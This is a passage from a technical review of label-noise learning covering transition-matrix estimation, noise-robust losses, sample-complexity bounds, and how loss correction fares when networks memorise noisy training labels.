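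They tuned this single parameter by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) notes that this search becomes impractical with many classes because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of classes.

### Reading T from near-certain examples

Without any clean labels, a learner can use inputs whose class is obvious. If a photograph certainly shows a dog, its noisy posterior is the "dog" row of T. The literature calls such inputs anchor points. Patrini and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for deep networks:

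1. Train a network on the noisy labels without correction. Its outputs estimate the noisy posterior.
2. For each class, search a large set of inputs for the one to which the network gives the highest probability of that label. The set needs no labels.
3. Use the network's probabilities for that input as the class's row of T.
4. Train again with a corrected loss, if desired starting from the first network.

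In most of their experiments, they used the input at the 97th percentile of probability in the second step instead of the one with the highest probability, which makes the estimate less dependent on one extreme output. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, the percentile worked very poorly and the maximum was better.

The search finds the right inputs if each label is more common in its own class than in any other. This condition can hold even when most examples of a class are mislabelled, as with the hoodies in the earlier clothing example. However, *Dual T* (2020) notes that the search has been proven to find anchor points only when there are two classes.

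### Why memorisation spoils the estimate

This procedure is circular because correction is supposed to help a network that would otherwise learn the noise, but the estimate of T comes from an uncorrected network trained on the same noisy labels. If this first network has memorised its training set, it gives every recorded label a probability close to 1, whether the label is right or wrong. A search over the training images then produces an estimated T in which each row has almost 1 for its own class and almost 0 for the others. This is nearly the identity matrix, so correcting with it has almost no effect.

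Stopping the first network early avoids this extreme case, but the noisy posterior remains hard to estimate. In synthetic experiments, *Dual T* found a much larger estimation error for the noisy posterior than for the clean one with the same number of examples. It attributes this to the network having to learn both how inputs determine classes and how classes turn into noisy labels. The second relationship is mostly random, which makes overfitting more likely.

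*Dual T* replaces part of the estimation with counting. It assigns each example the class to which the first network gives the highest probability, counts how often each recorded label occurs within each predicted class, and combines these counts with the network's probabilities at the anchor points. Counting is more reliable than estimating probabilities, but the method assumes that once the predicted class is known, the true class gives no further information about the recorded label. The circularity remains, because if the network has memorised the examples used for the count, each predicted class equals the recorded label and the counts also suggest that there is no noise.

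*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* estimates noise rates from groups of inputs, so it does not need to estimate a probability at any single input. For each class, it trains a selector to find a group, above a minimum size, in which that label is as common as possible. The frequencies of the recorded labels in that group are the estimated noise rates for the class. The version that ranks inputs by a classifier's score trains the classifier on one half of the data and counts labels in the other half, so memorised training labels do not enter the count.

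The paper also proves that the anchor-point method's error can fall as slowly as n to the power −α/(2α + d). Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of input dimensions, and α (unrelated to the weight above) is the smoothness of the posterior. With a smoothness of 1 and 10 dimensions, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. This is a worst case, and real images may be easier. The random error of the count is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

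The estimate is also biased if the group contains examples from other classes. When a label is 50 percentage points more common in its own class than in any other, the paper's bound on the error in T is four points for each point of impurity. A smaller group is usually purer but has a larger random error.

### What noisy labels cannot reveal

All these estimators need inputs that almost certainly belong to their class. Suppose that the clearest photographs in the cat-and-dog data show their animal with a probability of only 0.9. The clearest dog then has the label "dog" with a probability of 0.64, as calculated earlier, and the clearest cat has the label "cat" with a probability of 0.84. The procedure reads these numbers as entries of T, where the correct values are 0.7 and 0.9:

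| True class | True T: cat, dog | Estimated T: cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| Dog | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.36, 0.64 |

More noisy data cannot reveal this error, because the true matrix with photographs that are never clearer than 90% produces the same noisy-label probabilities at every input as the estimated matrix with some perfectly clear photographs. A model trained with forward correction using the estimated matrix would be miscalibrated, predicting a probability of 1 where the true probability is 0.9. Its decisions would still be right in this example, because the errors for the two classes balance and the threshold stays at one half.

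Errors in T may not be balanced, and unbalanced errors can reduce accuracy as well. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* gives a five-class example in which the correct matrix yields clean probabilities of 0.30 for class 4 and 0.25 for class 3. A change to two entries, amounting to 2% of the matrix, shifts these probabilities to 0.26 and 0.28, so the prediction switches to class 3.

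The same paper proposes T-revision to repair a poor estimate. The method starts with the matrix from the anchor-point procedure and adds a correction term, initially zero, to each entry. It then trains these terms together with the network on the noisy data and uses held-out noisy labels to decide when to stop. Its loss is a third form of correction, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the predicted clean probability of the recorded label divided by its predicted noisy probability. If the predicted clean probability of label 1 is 0.9 and the noise rate is 20%, a recorded label 1 gets a weight of 0.9/0.74 = 1.22 and a recorded label 0 gets 0.1/0.26 = 0.38. Computing the weights doesn't require inverting the matrix, and the loss cannot become negative.

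T-revision relies on this weighted loss approximating the clean loss, which a good T should make small. In tests with artificial noise, the revised matrices were closer to the true ones. But the weights are right only if the network's clean probabilities are already right. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states a general limit that when a learner estimates both T and the clean posterior, noisy data determine only their product. This limit applies to T-revision when the data contain no anchor points, so its result must then depend partly on the starting matrix and on how training proceeds.

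### Noise rates that differ between inputs

If every input has its own matrix T(x), the problem is harder, because evidence about label noise in a clear photograph no longer applies to a blurred one. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) give the example of an input that receives the positive label 70% of the time. Its true label could be positive with probability 1, with a flip rate of 30%. Or it could be positive with probability 0.7, with flip rates of 10% for positives and 23.3% for negatives. The noisy posterior is 0.7 in both cases.

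They prove that three independent noisy labels per input are necessary and sufficient to determine T(x), provided the matrix has an inverse. For two classes, counting the unknowns makes this plausible. There are three, the clean probability and the two flip rates. One label provides one number, its probability of being positive. Two labels provide two numbers, because there are three possible outcomes (zero, one or two positives) and their probabilities must sum to 1. By the same count, three labels provide three numbers, enough to match the unknowns. Even then, the labels cannot determine which class is which, so the learner needs a further assumption, for instance that most labels are right.

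Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 labels meet the requirement of three labels per image, but most datasets have only one. Liu and colleagues explain that some methods take the missing labels from an input's two nearest neighbours, assuming that all three inputs have the same true class and the same noise rates. In earlier measurements they cite, the neighbours shared the true class for more than 99% of inputs when the network used to measure similarity had been trained on clean labels. With noisy labels, the share was mostly around 80% or higher, so the circularity remains in a milder form. The theorem also assumes that the label probabilities are known exactly, and three labels are far too few to estimate them at a single input.

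Other methods restrict how the noise may vary. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) divides the input into noise-sensitive and noise-insensitive parts and uses both to approximate T(x). *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction* (Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand, 2026) covers the two-class case and lets the noise depend on the input but not on the class, so each example needs a single rate instead of a matrix. It gives several quick ways to estimate that rate and reports that the method generalises well on image, audio and tabular data, with neural networks and with boosted decision trees.

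Menon and colleagues proved that this kind of noise does not harm flexible models trained on unlimited data, as long as every noise rate is below one half. This makes the noise suitable for testing the second half of Patrini and colleagues' remark.

### Losses that need no T

Some losses tolerate noise without any estimate of its rates. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, study losses that always add up to the same constant C over all K possible labels. Let R be a model's average loss on clean labels. Under symmetric noise with rate ρ, a label is correct with probability 1 − ρ, and the wrong labels share the remaining loss, C − R. The average noisy loss is therefore

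(1 − ρ) × R + ρ/(K − 1) × (C − R) = (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) × R + constant

The factor in front of R preserves the order of the classes under symmetric noise. As long as it is positive, the model with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss, even if the model is not flexible.

Mean absolute error has this property. Up to a constant factor, it is 1 minus the predicted probability of the recorded label. For a prediction of 0.9, the losses for the two labels are 0.1 and 0.9, which sum to 1, as they do for any prediction. The two cross-entropy losses sum to 2.41 at a prediction of 0.9 and to 1.39 at 0.5.

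One drawback of this tolerance is that the network learns little from labels that contradict it. Under mean absolute error, a recorded label 0 pushes the score of class 1 down with a force of only 0.09. Toner and Storkey note that this loss fits datasets with many classes very poorly. It is also minimized by complete certainty in the most probable class, so it cannot provide calibrated probabilities. For class-conditional noise, Ghosh and colleagues prove tolerance only if T is diagonally dominant and some model has a clean loss of zero, which for mean absolute error means that the inputs fully determine their labels.

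Practitioners often use compromises between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. Generalised cross-entropy is (1 − p^a)/a, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label and a is a setting between 0 and 1. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a multiple of mean absolute error to cross-entropy. Toner and Storkey prove that both are forward corrections that replace T with a non-linear rule for converting clean probabilities into noisy ones.

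When a = 0.5, generalised cross-entropy is lowest at probabilities proportional to the squares of the noisy ones. Noisy probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26 become 0.89 and 0.11, close to the clean values of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example. But if the class is certain and 20% of labels are wrong, the noisy probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and squaring gives the true class a probability of only 0.94 instead of 1. This correction assumes that annotators make no mistakes on inputs whose class is certain. Choosing a value for a therefore means guessing how errors depend on ambiguity instead of estimating T.

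## What a finite noisy sample costs and how much correction can recover

Even when noise leaves the most probable class unchanged, it makes that class harder to identify from a limited number of labels. Part of this difficulty is unavoidable, because noisy labels contain less information than clean ones and no loss function can restore what is missing. But training that doesn't account for the noise may also make poor use of the remaining information, and correction can help with that.

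### Less information in every label

Feng and colleagues measure the lost information for a learner that is considering several candidate clean posteriors, one of which is true. The mutual information between the label and the true candidate is the average amount, in bits, by which one label reduces the learner's uncertainty about which candidate is true. The noisy label depends on the true candidate only through the clean label, so at any input

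information in the clean label = information in the noisy label + information the clean label would still add

The last term cannot be negative, so a noisy label never carries more information than a clean one. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The noisy label carries strictly less information whenever the candidates disagree about the relative probabilities of classes that the noise mixes up.

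Suppose the probability of class 1 at some input is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. A clean label then carries 0.53 bits of information about which value is correct. Symmetric noise of 20% moves the two probabilities to 0.74 and 0.26, and a label carries 0.17 bits, about a third as much. At 40% noise it carries 0.019 bits, so a clean label carries about 29 times as much information as a noisy one.

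The theorem assumes T is known, so knowing T exactly does not raise this limit. T gives the rate of each kind of label error but not which labels are wrong, and a corrected loss is computed from T and the same noisy labels. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) show an equivalent limit for prediction in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*. The best achievable worst-case risk from noisy labels is never lower than from the same number of clean labels, because someone with clean labels could add the noise and then use any method designed for noisy labels.

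The theorem in Feng and colleagues' paper doesn't establish their further conclusion that networks overfit noisy data because the labels contain too little information. Deleting half of a clean training set also removes information, but it leaves no wrong labels for a network to memorise.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues measure how much a given kind of noise weakens the label signal, which the data processing inequality does not quantify. Their measure, relative signal strength, compares the lead of the most probable class before and after the noise. For each other class j, they divide the top noisy class's lead over j in the noisy posterior by the top clean class's lead over j in the clean posterior. The relative signal strength at an input is the smallest of these ratios. In one of their examples, the clean posterior is (0, 1, 0) and the noisy one is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The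 leads shrink from 1 to 0.3 and from 1 to 0.5, so the strength is 0.3.

The strength is zero wherever noise changes the most probable class. Otherwise, for two classes, it is the noisy probability's distance from one half divided by the clean probability's distance from one half. In the cat-and-dog data, where annotators mislabel 10% of cats and 30% of dogs, a photograph that shows a dog with probability 0.9 gets the label "dog" 64% of the time, so its strength is 0.14/0.4 = 0.35. A photograph that shows a cat with probability 0.6 gets the label "cat" 66% of the time, so its strength is 0.16/0.1 = 1.6. A strength above 1 means the noise makes the right answer easier to find. This happens for the second photograph because the errors favour cats.

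The measure concerns only the choice of the top class, not calibration. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the clean posterior (0.05, 0.7, 0.25). A noisy posterior of (0.25, 0.7, 0.05) matches it less closely than (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) but has a slightly higher strength, 0.69 against 0.67.

### How many more examples noise requires

Zhu and colleagues use this measure to bound a classifier's excess error over the Bayes classifier. They consider all problems in which the strength exceeds some value κ on all but a share ε of the inputs. For every learner that sees only n noisy examples, some problem of this kind gives an expected excess error of at least

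(K − 1)/K × ε + c/(κ√n)

where c is a constant. They also bound the excess error of a learner that ignores the noise and picks, from a given family, the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

ε + √(V/n)/κ

Here V is the Natarajan dimension, a measure of the family's complexity. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be given two possible labels so that the family contains a classifier for every combination of those labels. The bound requires the family to include the best classifier for the noisy labels.

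Both bounds have one term that more data cannot reduce and one sampling term that falls with the square root of n. To keep the sampling term constant when κ falls, n must grow in proportion to 1/κ². Under symmetric noise, the strength at every input is the factor 1 − ρK/(K − 1) from the earlier derivation, which gives these multiples:

| Noise rate | Strength, 2 classes | Examples needed | Strength, 10 classes | Examples needed |
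|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times | 0.89 | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 times | 0.78 | 1.7 times |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.25 times | 0.67 | 2.25 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times | 0.56 | 3.2 times |
| 80% | – | – | 0.11 | 81 times |

By this measure, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise are equivalent to about 15,400 images with clean labels. Noise does less damage with ten classes than with fewer because the errors are spread over nine wrong labels, each much less common than the right one.

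The square arises because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If a certain kind of photograph shows a dog 60% of the time, it takes about 96 clean labels for the lead over 50% to reach two standard errors. With 30% noise, the label is "dog" 54% of the time, and reaching two standard errors takes about 620 labels.

The strength of human labelling errors varies between inputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore also allow it to be arbitrarily close to zero, as long as the share of inputs with a strength below κ shrinks at least as fast as some power of κ. If that share is proportional to κ, the sampling term of their bound falls only with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of four times as many. Their estimates for the worst set of human labels on CIFAR-10 are compatible with such a condition.

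Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove similar bounds for two classes, assuming that the two flip rates at any input sum to at most ρ. Ordinary training has an excess error of at most 3ρ plus a sampling error, and on some problem every learner has an excess error of at least ρ/16, however many noisy examples it has. Without the sampling error, both bounds are proportional to ρ, but the upper bound is 48 times the lower. At ρ = 0.1, they are 30% and 0.6%.

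### What the bounds imply for a learner that knows T

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal, and Im and Grigas conclude that methods such as loss correction are unnecessary unless one makes further assumptions. Both results concern learners that have only noisy labels. A learner that also knows T has more information, and the proofs show which part of the error this information could remove.

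In their proof, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem that is hard for two separate reasons. A share ε of the inputs always receives the label 1, although their true class could be any of the K classes, so the learner can only guess and is wrong on them with probability (K − 1)/K. If T is invertible, a learner that knew T for these inputs could determine the true class from the label frequencies and avoid this part of the error. If the noise turns every class into label 1, the error remains even when T is known, because the labels carry no information about the true class.

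At most of the other inputs, two classes are almost equally common among the noisy labels, and the learner must find out which is ahead. The same symmetric T is compatible with either answer, so knowing it doesn't help. The learner still has to count labels, and the term c/(κ√n) survives. (As printed, the construction gives one further input a clean probability above 1 when κ is below 1. The proof ignores the error at that input, so one can repair it by making the class there certain.)

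Im and Grigas's proof also depends on the learner not knowing T. With ρ = 0.5, it compares an input that is positive with probability 2/3, where 25% of positives are flipped, with one that is positive with probability 1/3, where 25% of negatives are flipped. In both cases, the observed label is positive with probability 1/2, so a learner cannot tell the two cases apart from any number of labels unless it knows the flip rates.

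Correction with a known T can therefore remove the error that persists with unlimited data, as earlier sections derived. If the family of classifiers has limited complexity, it cannot improve the worst-case sampling term by more than a constant and logarithmic factors. That constant could still be large, because the upper and lower bounds match only in how they scale. The constant is about 0.0009 in the proof of the lower bound and 16 in the upper bound.

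The upper bound is also almost uninformative for large networks. For a family with V = 10 and ten classes, 50,000 clean examples give a bound of 64 percentage points of excess error. Symmetric noise of 40% raises it to 115 points, although excess error cannot exceed 100. If a network can fit any labels on its training inputs, V is at least n and the bound is always above 100 points. The bound also assumes that the learner minimises the number of mistakes, but networks minimise cross-entropy. Zhu and colleagues recommend ignoring the noise only when training a simple classifier on features learned without the noisy labels.

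### When knowing T saves examples

The simplest finite-sample learner pools similar inputs and counts their labels. It shows when T can improve accuracy and when it cannot.

Under symmetric noise, correcting with T changes this learner's confidence but not the class it predicts. Forward correction finds the clean probabilities that make the observed label counts most likely. Each class's probability is its share of the observed labels, rescaled and reduced by a constant, or zero if the result would be negative. The class with the most labels therefore keeps the highest probability at every sample size.

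Asymmetric noise can give a different result even if it leaves every top class unchanged. Suppose that every photograph in the cat-and-dog data shows its more likely animal with probability 0.9. Dogs then get the label "dog" 64% of the time and cats get it 16% of the time. A learner that ignores the noise predicts "dog" when more than half the labels say so. One that knows T predicts "dog" when more than 40% do, because 40% is the noisy probability at which cats and dogs are equally likely. Both are always right with unlimited data, but their cutoffs are at different distances from the true frequencies. With seven labels for each kind of photograph, they find the more likely animal this often:

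| Photograph | Ignoring the noise | Knowing T |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 78.3% | 93.7% |
| Cat | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.5% |

The average gain is about four percentage points with seven labels and about one point with 51. It exists only because the sample is finite, so it is the kind of help that Patrini and colleagues expected. T changes the signal strength from 0.35 for dogs and 0.85 for cats to 0.6 for both. If fewer than about a third of the photographs show dogs, correction with the true T lowers accuracy because the losses on cats outweigh the gains on dogs.

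A network has to learn which inputs to pool, and T can also help with this. Forward correction restricts the predicted noisy probabilities to the range that T allows, which is 0.2 to 0.8 for two classes with 20% symmetric noise. Consider ten similar photographs, eight labeled "dog" and two labeled "cat". If the network treats them alike, the total cross-entropy is 5.0 with or without correction. If it separates the two exceptions and fits every label, the total falls to zero without correction but only to 2.2 with it. Fitting the exceptions therefore lowers the loss by 5.0 without correction and by 2.8 with it. A penalty on complicated functions that adds between 2.8 and 5.0 to the loss for this split would prevent it only under forward correction. Without such a penalty, the network would make the split in either case, because it lowers both losses.

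### How correction can add error

Backward correction inverts T, which magnifies the random variation in the labels. Van Rooyen and Williamson bound the effect for a learner that knows T and chooses among N classifiers. The expected clean loss is at most the average corrected loss on the sample plus

M × √(2 ln N / n)

where M is the largest absolute value that the corrected loss can take. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, M is 1 with clean labels. With two classes and symmetric noise, the corrected values are −0.33 and 1.33 at a noise rate of 20%, and −2 and 3 at 40%. Keeping the last term constant then takes 1.8 and 9 times as many examples.

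For this loss, however, the larger values do no harm compared with ignoring the noise. The corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus ρ, divided by 1 − 2ρ, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary loss on every sample. Backward correction therefore selects the same classifier as uncorrected training, and the bound is larger because of the noise itself.

Cross-entropy behaves differently. With two classes and symmetric noise, the average loss on noisy labels is

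(1 − 2ρ) × clean loss + 2ρ × loss on a random label

The average loss on a random label is 0.69 at a prediction of 0.5, 1.20 at 0.9 and 2.31 at 0.99, so uncorrected training penalises confidence. This penalty biases the predicted probabilities towards one half, but it can also stabilise a model trained on few examples, as deliberate regularisation does. Backward correction subtracts the penalty and divides the rest by 1 − 2ρ. If the sample is small enough, removing the penalty can increase the error from random variation by more than it reduces the error from bias, even when T is exact.

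The performance bounds of Natarajan and colleagues multiply the model-complexity term by the steepness of the corrected loss. Under symmetric noise, the corrected loss can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as steep as the original, half the general limit given earlier. This factor is 1.67 at 20% noise and 5 at 40%, so the same guarantee can take 2.8 times as many examples at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. These are upper limits, and the number of examples actually needed may be much lower.

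Forward correction doesn't invert T, and its loss varies much less than that of backward correction. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and labels are flipped at random at a rate of 20%, the loss on one label has a standard deviation of 0.88 without correction, 1.46 with backward correction and 0.42 with forward correction. Part of this reduction has no benefit, because the forward loss also differs less between good and bad predictions.

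### From one label per image to ten

Feng and colleagues tested the role of information by increasing the number of noisy labels for each CIFAR-10 image from one to ten. They compared correction using the true T with perfect sample selection, which keeps every correct label and discards every wrong one. As the number of labels grew, correction's accuracy rose steadily and approached that of perfect selection. Correction had a markedly lower expected calibration error than selection.

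When each image has few labels, perfect selection is more accurate than correction, but it also uses information that T does not contain, namely which individual labels are wrong. The gap therefore does not mean that correction uses its own information badly. At a symmetric noise rate of 40%, for example, selection would keep about 30,000 correctly labelled images out of 50,000, while under the minimax bounds the full noisy set is equivalent to about 15,400. With ten labels per image, at least one label is correct for 99.99% of images, so further labels can improve selection very little. They still help correction to identify the right class, which would explain why the gap closes.

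The comparison does not show whether correction reduces the amount of data needed, because that would require a baseline trained on the same labels without correction. Extra labels add information, but they also hinder memorisation, since a network can memorise a single label for an example, right or wrong, but cannot fit ten that disagree. The improvement may come partly from each effect.

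## What a corrected loss does when the network memorises its training labels

Most training sets have only one label per image, and a high-capacity network can eventually fit all of those labels. Forward correction does not prevent this even with the right T, as Feng and colleagues found when they trained an 18-layer network for up to 800 epochs (passes through the training set), compared with 120 in their standard experiments. They used artificially mislabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and gave the network the true T, so errors in estimating T could not be the cause. They also left out techniques that published methods often add, such as combining several networks.

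With forward correction, test accuracy reached a higher early peak than with uncorrected training, and the gap was larger on CIFAR-100. Accuracy then fell until correction had no advantage. This decline occurred even with a perfect estimate of T, although researchers had mostly blamed loss correction's disappointing results on poor estimates.

Feng and colleagues explain the early lead with their theorem for unlimited data, in which correction improves accuracy wherever noise has changed the most probable class. They expect more such images in CIFAR-100 because its classes are harder to tell apart. The theorem cannot explain a lead under symmetric noise below the threshold, because such noise never changes the most probable class. Any gain in accuracy there must come from the limits of the sample or of the training. Patrini and colleagues expected correction to help when the sample is limited.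 Feng and colleagues' other explanation fits this case better. They say that forward correction reduces the influence of labels that contradict the network's predictions, so the network takes longer to fit wrong labels.

The decline can still be small after a more ordinary length of training. In their 2026 paper on margin regularisation, Zhang and colleagues also supplied the true T and compared 200 epochs of forward correction with a run they stopped early. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the longer run was 0.9 percentage points less accurate (89.1% against 90.0%). With 80% noise, the gap was 3.6 points (68.4% against 72.0%).

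### How T becomes a lookup table

Suppose the network's prediction for each training image can be fitted separately. For an image with recorded label k, the forward loss depends only on the probability of k after T is applied to the prediction. That probability is an average of the entries in column k of T, weighted by the predicted probability of each possible true class. An average cannot exceed its largest entry, so the loss is lowest when all the predicted probability is on the class with the largest entry in that column.

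A network that fully minimises the forward loss predicts, for each training image, the class most likely to produce the recorded label. This prediction depends only on T and the recorded label, not on what the picture shows. A network trained without correction predicts the recorded label itself.

Under symmetric noise, each column contains 1 − ρ on the diagonal and ρ/(K − 1) everywhere else. The diagonal entry is the largest as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K, so the table returns the recorded label and correction changes nothing. If every image has one clear class, both networks match the true labels on a fraction 1 − ρ of the images, or 60% when the noise rate is 40%.

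The table does change labels when the noise is above the threshold. Suppose annotators swap two classes 60% of the time:

| True class | Recorded as 0 | Recorded as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The largest entry in each column now belongs to the other class, so the table reverses every label. The memorised predictions match the truth 60% of the time with correction, compared with 40% without it.

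Feng and colleagues' proof that correction loses all its advantage covers only symmetric noise, but the same argument works for every T in which the largest entry of each column lies on the diagonal. With two classes, this holds whenever the flip rates add up to less than 1, as they do in the earlier clothing example, where they are 60% for hoodies and 5% for windbreakers. Forward correction could recover the hoodies with unlimited data, but a network that has memorised its labels classifies only 40% of the hoodies in its training set as hoodies, with or without correction.

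### A table that changes correct labels

With three or more classes, a diagonally dominant T can have columns whose largest entry is off the diagonal. Feng and colleagues construct an example with birds, dogs and cats. The last two columns below give the share of training images whose memorised prediction is right, assuming that each image has one clear class:

| True class | Recorded as bird | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat | Right without correction | Right with forward correction |
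|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 50% | 95% |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 40% | 35% |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 34% | 0% |

The label "dog" is most likely for an image of a bird (0.45, against 0.40 for an image of a dog), so the table changes "dog" to "bird". It changes "cat" to "dog" for the same reason. This corrects many mislabelled birds, but it also relabels correctly labelled dogs as birds and correctly labelled cats as dogs. No recorded label leads to the prediction "cat".

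Feng and colleagues call the balance between these gains and losses fragile, and it depends on how common the classes are. If all three are equally common, the lookup table is right 43.3% of the time and the recorded labels 41.3%. In that case the table can never do worse overall than the recorded labels, because it picks the most likely true class for each label. But it ignores class frequencies. If 80% of the images show cats and the rest are split evenly between the other two classes, its accuracy falls to 13%, compared with 36% for the recorded labels.

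### Complete confidence in wrong labels

The lookup table always assigns probability 1 to one class, so its expected calibration error is 1 minus its accuracy, with or without loss correction.

With 40% symmetric noise and clear images, this error is 40 percentage points. Uncorrected training produces an error of the same size with unlimited data, though the network is then underconfident rather than overconfident. Forward correction has zero error with unlimited data, so memorisation removes the one benefit that correction has in principle under symmetric noise.

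### Stalled gradients

Training does not always reach the predictions in the lookup table. The forward gradient for the score of class i is p_i × (1 − T_ik/S), where S is the predicted probability of the recorded label k. When the network is certain of one class, right or wrong, all these gradients are zero, because T_ik equals S for that class and p_i is zero for the others.

In the three-class example, this can stop training on an image recorded as a dog. The forward loss is lowest when the network predicts "bird". If the network considers "dog" and "bird" equally likely, the gradient pushing up the score for "bird" has a magnitude of 0.03. If it already gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 and "bird" the remaining 0.01, the magnitude is about 0.001. Feng and colleagues conclude that a network that has come to predict the recorded label tends to keep predicting it, so in practice forward correction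 often ends with the recorded labels even where the table would change them.

They support this with a diagram of the gradients for three classes, not with the predictions of trained networks. They also describe the network as approaching the recorded labels early in training. For mislabelled images, this conflicts with their explanation of the early peak, which is that networks learn general patterns first and individual wrong labels later.

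If the network learns general patterns first, it may already be nearly certain of the true class when it starts to fit a wrong label, and the stall then protects the correct prediction. With two classes and 20% symmetric noise, when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, a wrong label produces a logit gradient of magnitude 0.03 under forward correction, compared with 0.99 without it. This delays memorisation but does not prevent it, because the wrong label still produces a nonzero gradient in every epoch.

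### What the proof leaves out

The theorem about memorised labels assumes that the training set contains every possible input exactly once, each with a single noisy label. Every test input is then also a training input, so the network never has to generalise. A real training set contains almost none of the possible images, so the theorem does not describe what the network predicts for images it was not trained on.

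Test accuracy can be much higher than the share of correct training labels. In one of Toner and Storkey's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 40% of the training labels were correct, but a network trained without loss correction classified 67% of the test digits correctly. Either it had not memorised every label, or its predictions on new digits were better than those on the mislabelled ones.

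The proof also doesn't cover how long a network takes to reach the lowest loss. The 800-epoch experiment partly addresses this by tracking test accuracy over time. Together, the two results support the claim that, under symmetric noise, the forward loss itself does not preserve an early lead if training continues until the network has fitted every label. This is narrower than the claim that correction fails.

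### Frequent and rare kinds of image

If a network treats similar images alike, their combined labels can make up for each image having only one. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* models this with inputs that appear several times in the training set, each time with a new noisy label. Without correction, the network reproduces the proportion of each label an input received, while with backward correction it reproduces those proportions multiplied by the inverse of T and clipped to between 0 and 1.

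For two classes and 20% symmetric noise, the corrected share of the true class is (s − 0.2)/0.6, where s is its share of the labels recorded for an input. If seven of ten labels are right, the corrected share is 0.83, so the error at that input falls from 30% to 17%. If only four are right, the corrected share is 0.33 and the error rises from 60% to 67%. Correction moves the prediction further towards the majority label, which helps when most labels are right and hurts when most are wrong. If all the labels agree, correction doesn't change the prediction.

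The number of labels per input determines how often each of these happens:

| Labels per input | Helps, 20% noise | Hurts, 20% noise | Helps, 40% noise | Hurts, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 38% | 10% | 43% | 29% |
| 15 | 96% | 0.4% | 79% | 21% |

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* proves general bounds of this kind. Correction does no harm when most of an input's labels are right. To make this 95% likely, the bound requires 17 labels for that input at 20% noise and 150 at 40%. For rare inputs, the paper proves that correction has a non-negligible chance of making the prediction worse. It also shows that errors on frequent inputs reduce overall accuracy more, so the most harmful wrong labels are the easiest to correct.

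The paper's warning about rare inputs concerns the chance of harm at a particular input, not the average result. Correction lowers the error when most of an input's labels are right and raises it by the same amount when an equally large majority are wrong. Under symmetric noise below 50%, the first case is always more probable, so correction lowers the error on average, even with three labels. Label smoothing, which mixes every recorded label with an equal probability for all classes, has a lower error than correction when most of an input's labels are wrong and a higher one when most are right.

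A network that fits each photograph separately is in the first row of the table, where correction has no effect. This agrees with the lookup-table result for symmetric noise. The remaining benefit of correction therefore depends on how much the network pools similar images.

### Backward correction and weighted losses

The cut-off at 0 and 1 in the model above hides a problem with backward correction. The corrected loss equals the clean loss on average only if the network's prediction does not depend on which labels the noise flipped. A network that memorises its labels violates this condition, a problem that *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* calls the memorization paradox.

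Consider two classes, clear images and 20% symmetric noise, and compare a network that predicts every recorded label with one that predicts every true class, both with a probability of 0.999:

| Network predicts | Average backward loss on the training set | Average loss on the clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | −2.30 | 1.38 |
| True classes | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The backward loss is far lower for the first network than for the second, although the first network's predictions are much worse. The gap grows without limit as the first network becomes more confident. Even when that network is completely certain, training still pushes the recorded label's score up, with a gradient of magnitude 0.33.

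Feng and colleagues left backward correction out of their main analysis because its loss has no lower limit, which makes training prone to collapse. They cite work on related losses by Kiryo and colleagues (2017), who studied learning from positive and unlabelled examples, and Chou and colleagues (2020), who studied labels that name a class the example does not belong to. Kiryo and colleagues addressed the problem by using a risk estimate that cannot become negative.

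Methods that only reweight examples, such as Natarajan and colleagues' weighting for two classes, have a milder problem. A network that fits every label with certainty has zero loss on each example, whatever the positive weights, so weighted and unweighted training have the same lowest loss and the same predictions on the training set. The weights still influence which labels the network fits first, so they matter more if training stops early or if a penalty on large parameters keeps the loss above zero.

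### Keeping the loss above the entropy of the noise

Toner and Storkey's remedy is to stop the training loss from falling to a level that only memorisation can reach. Even a perfect model cannot predict random label errors, so its average loss on noisy labels is at least the entropy of those labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. If every image has one clear class and the noise is symmetric, the entropy is

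B = −(1 − ρ) × ln(1 − ρ) − ρ × ln(ρ/(K − 1))

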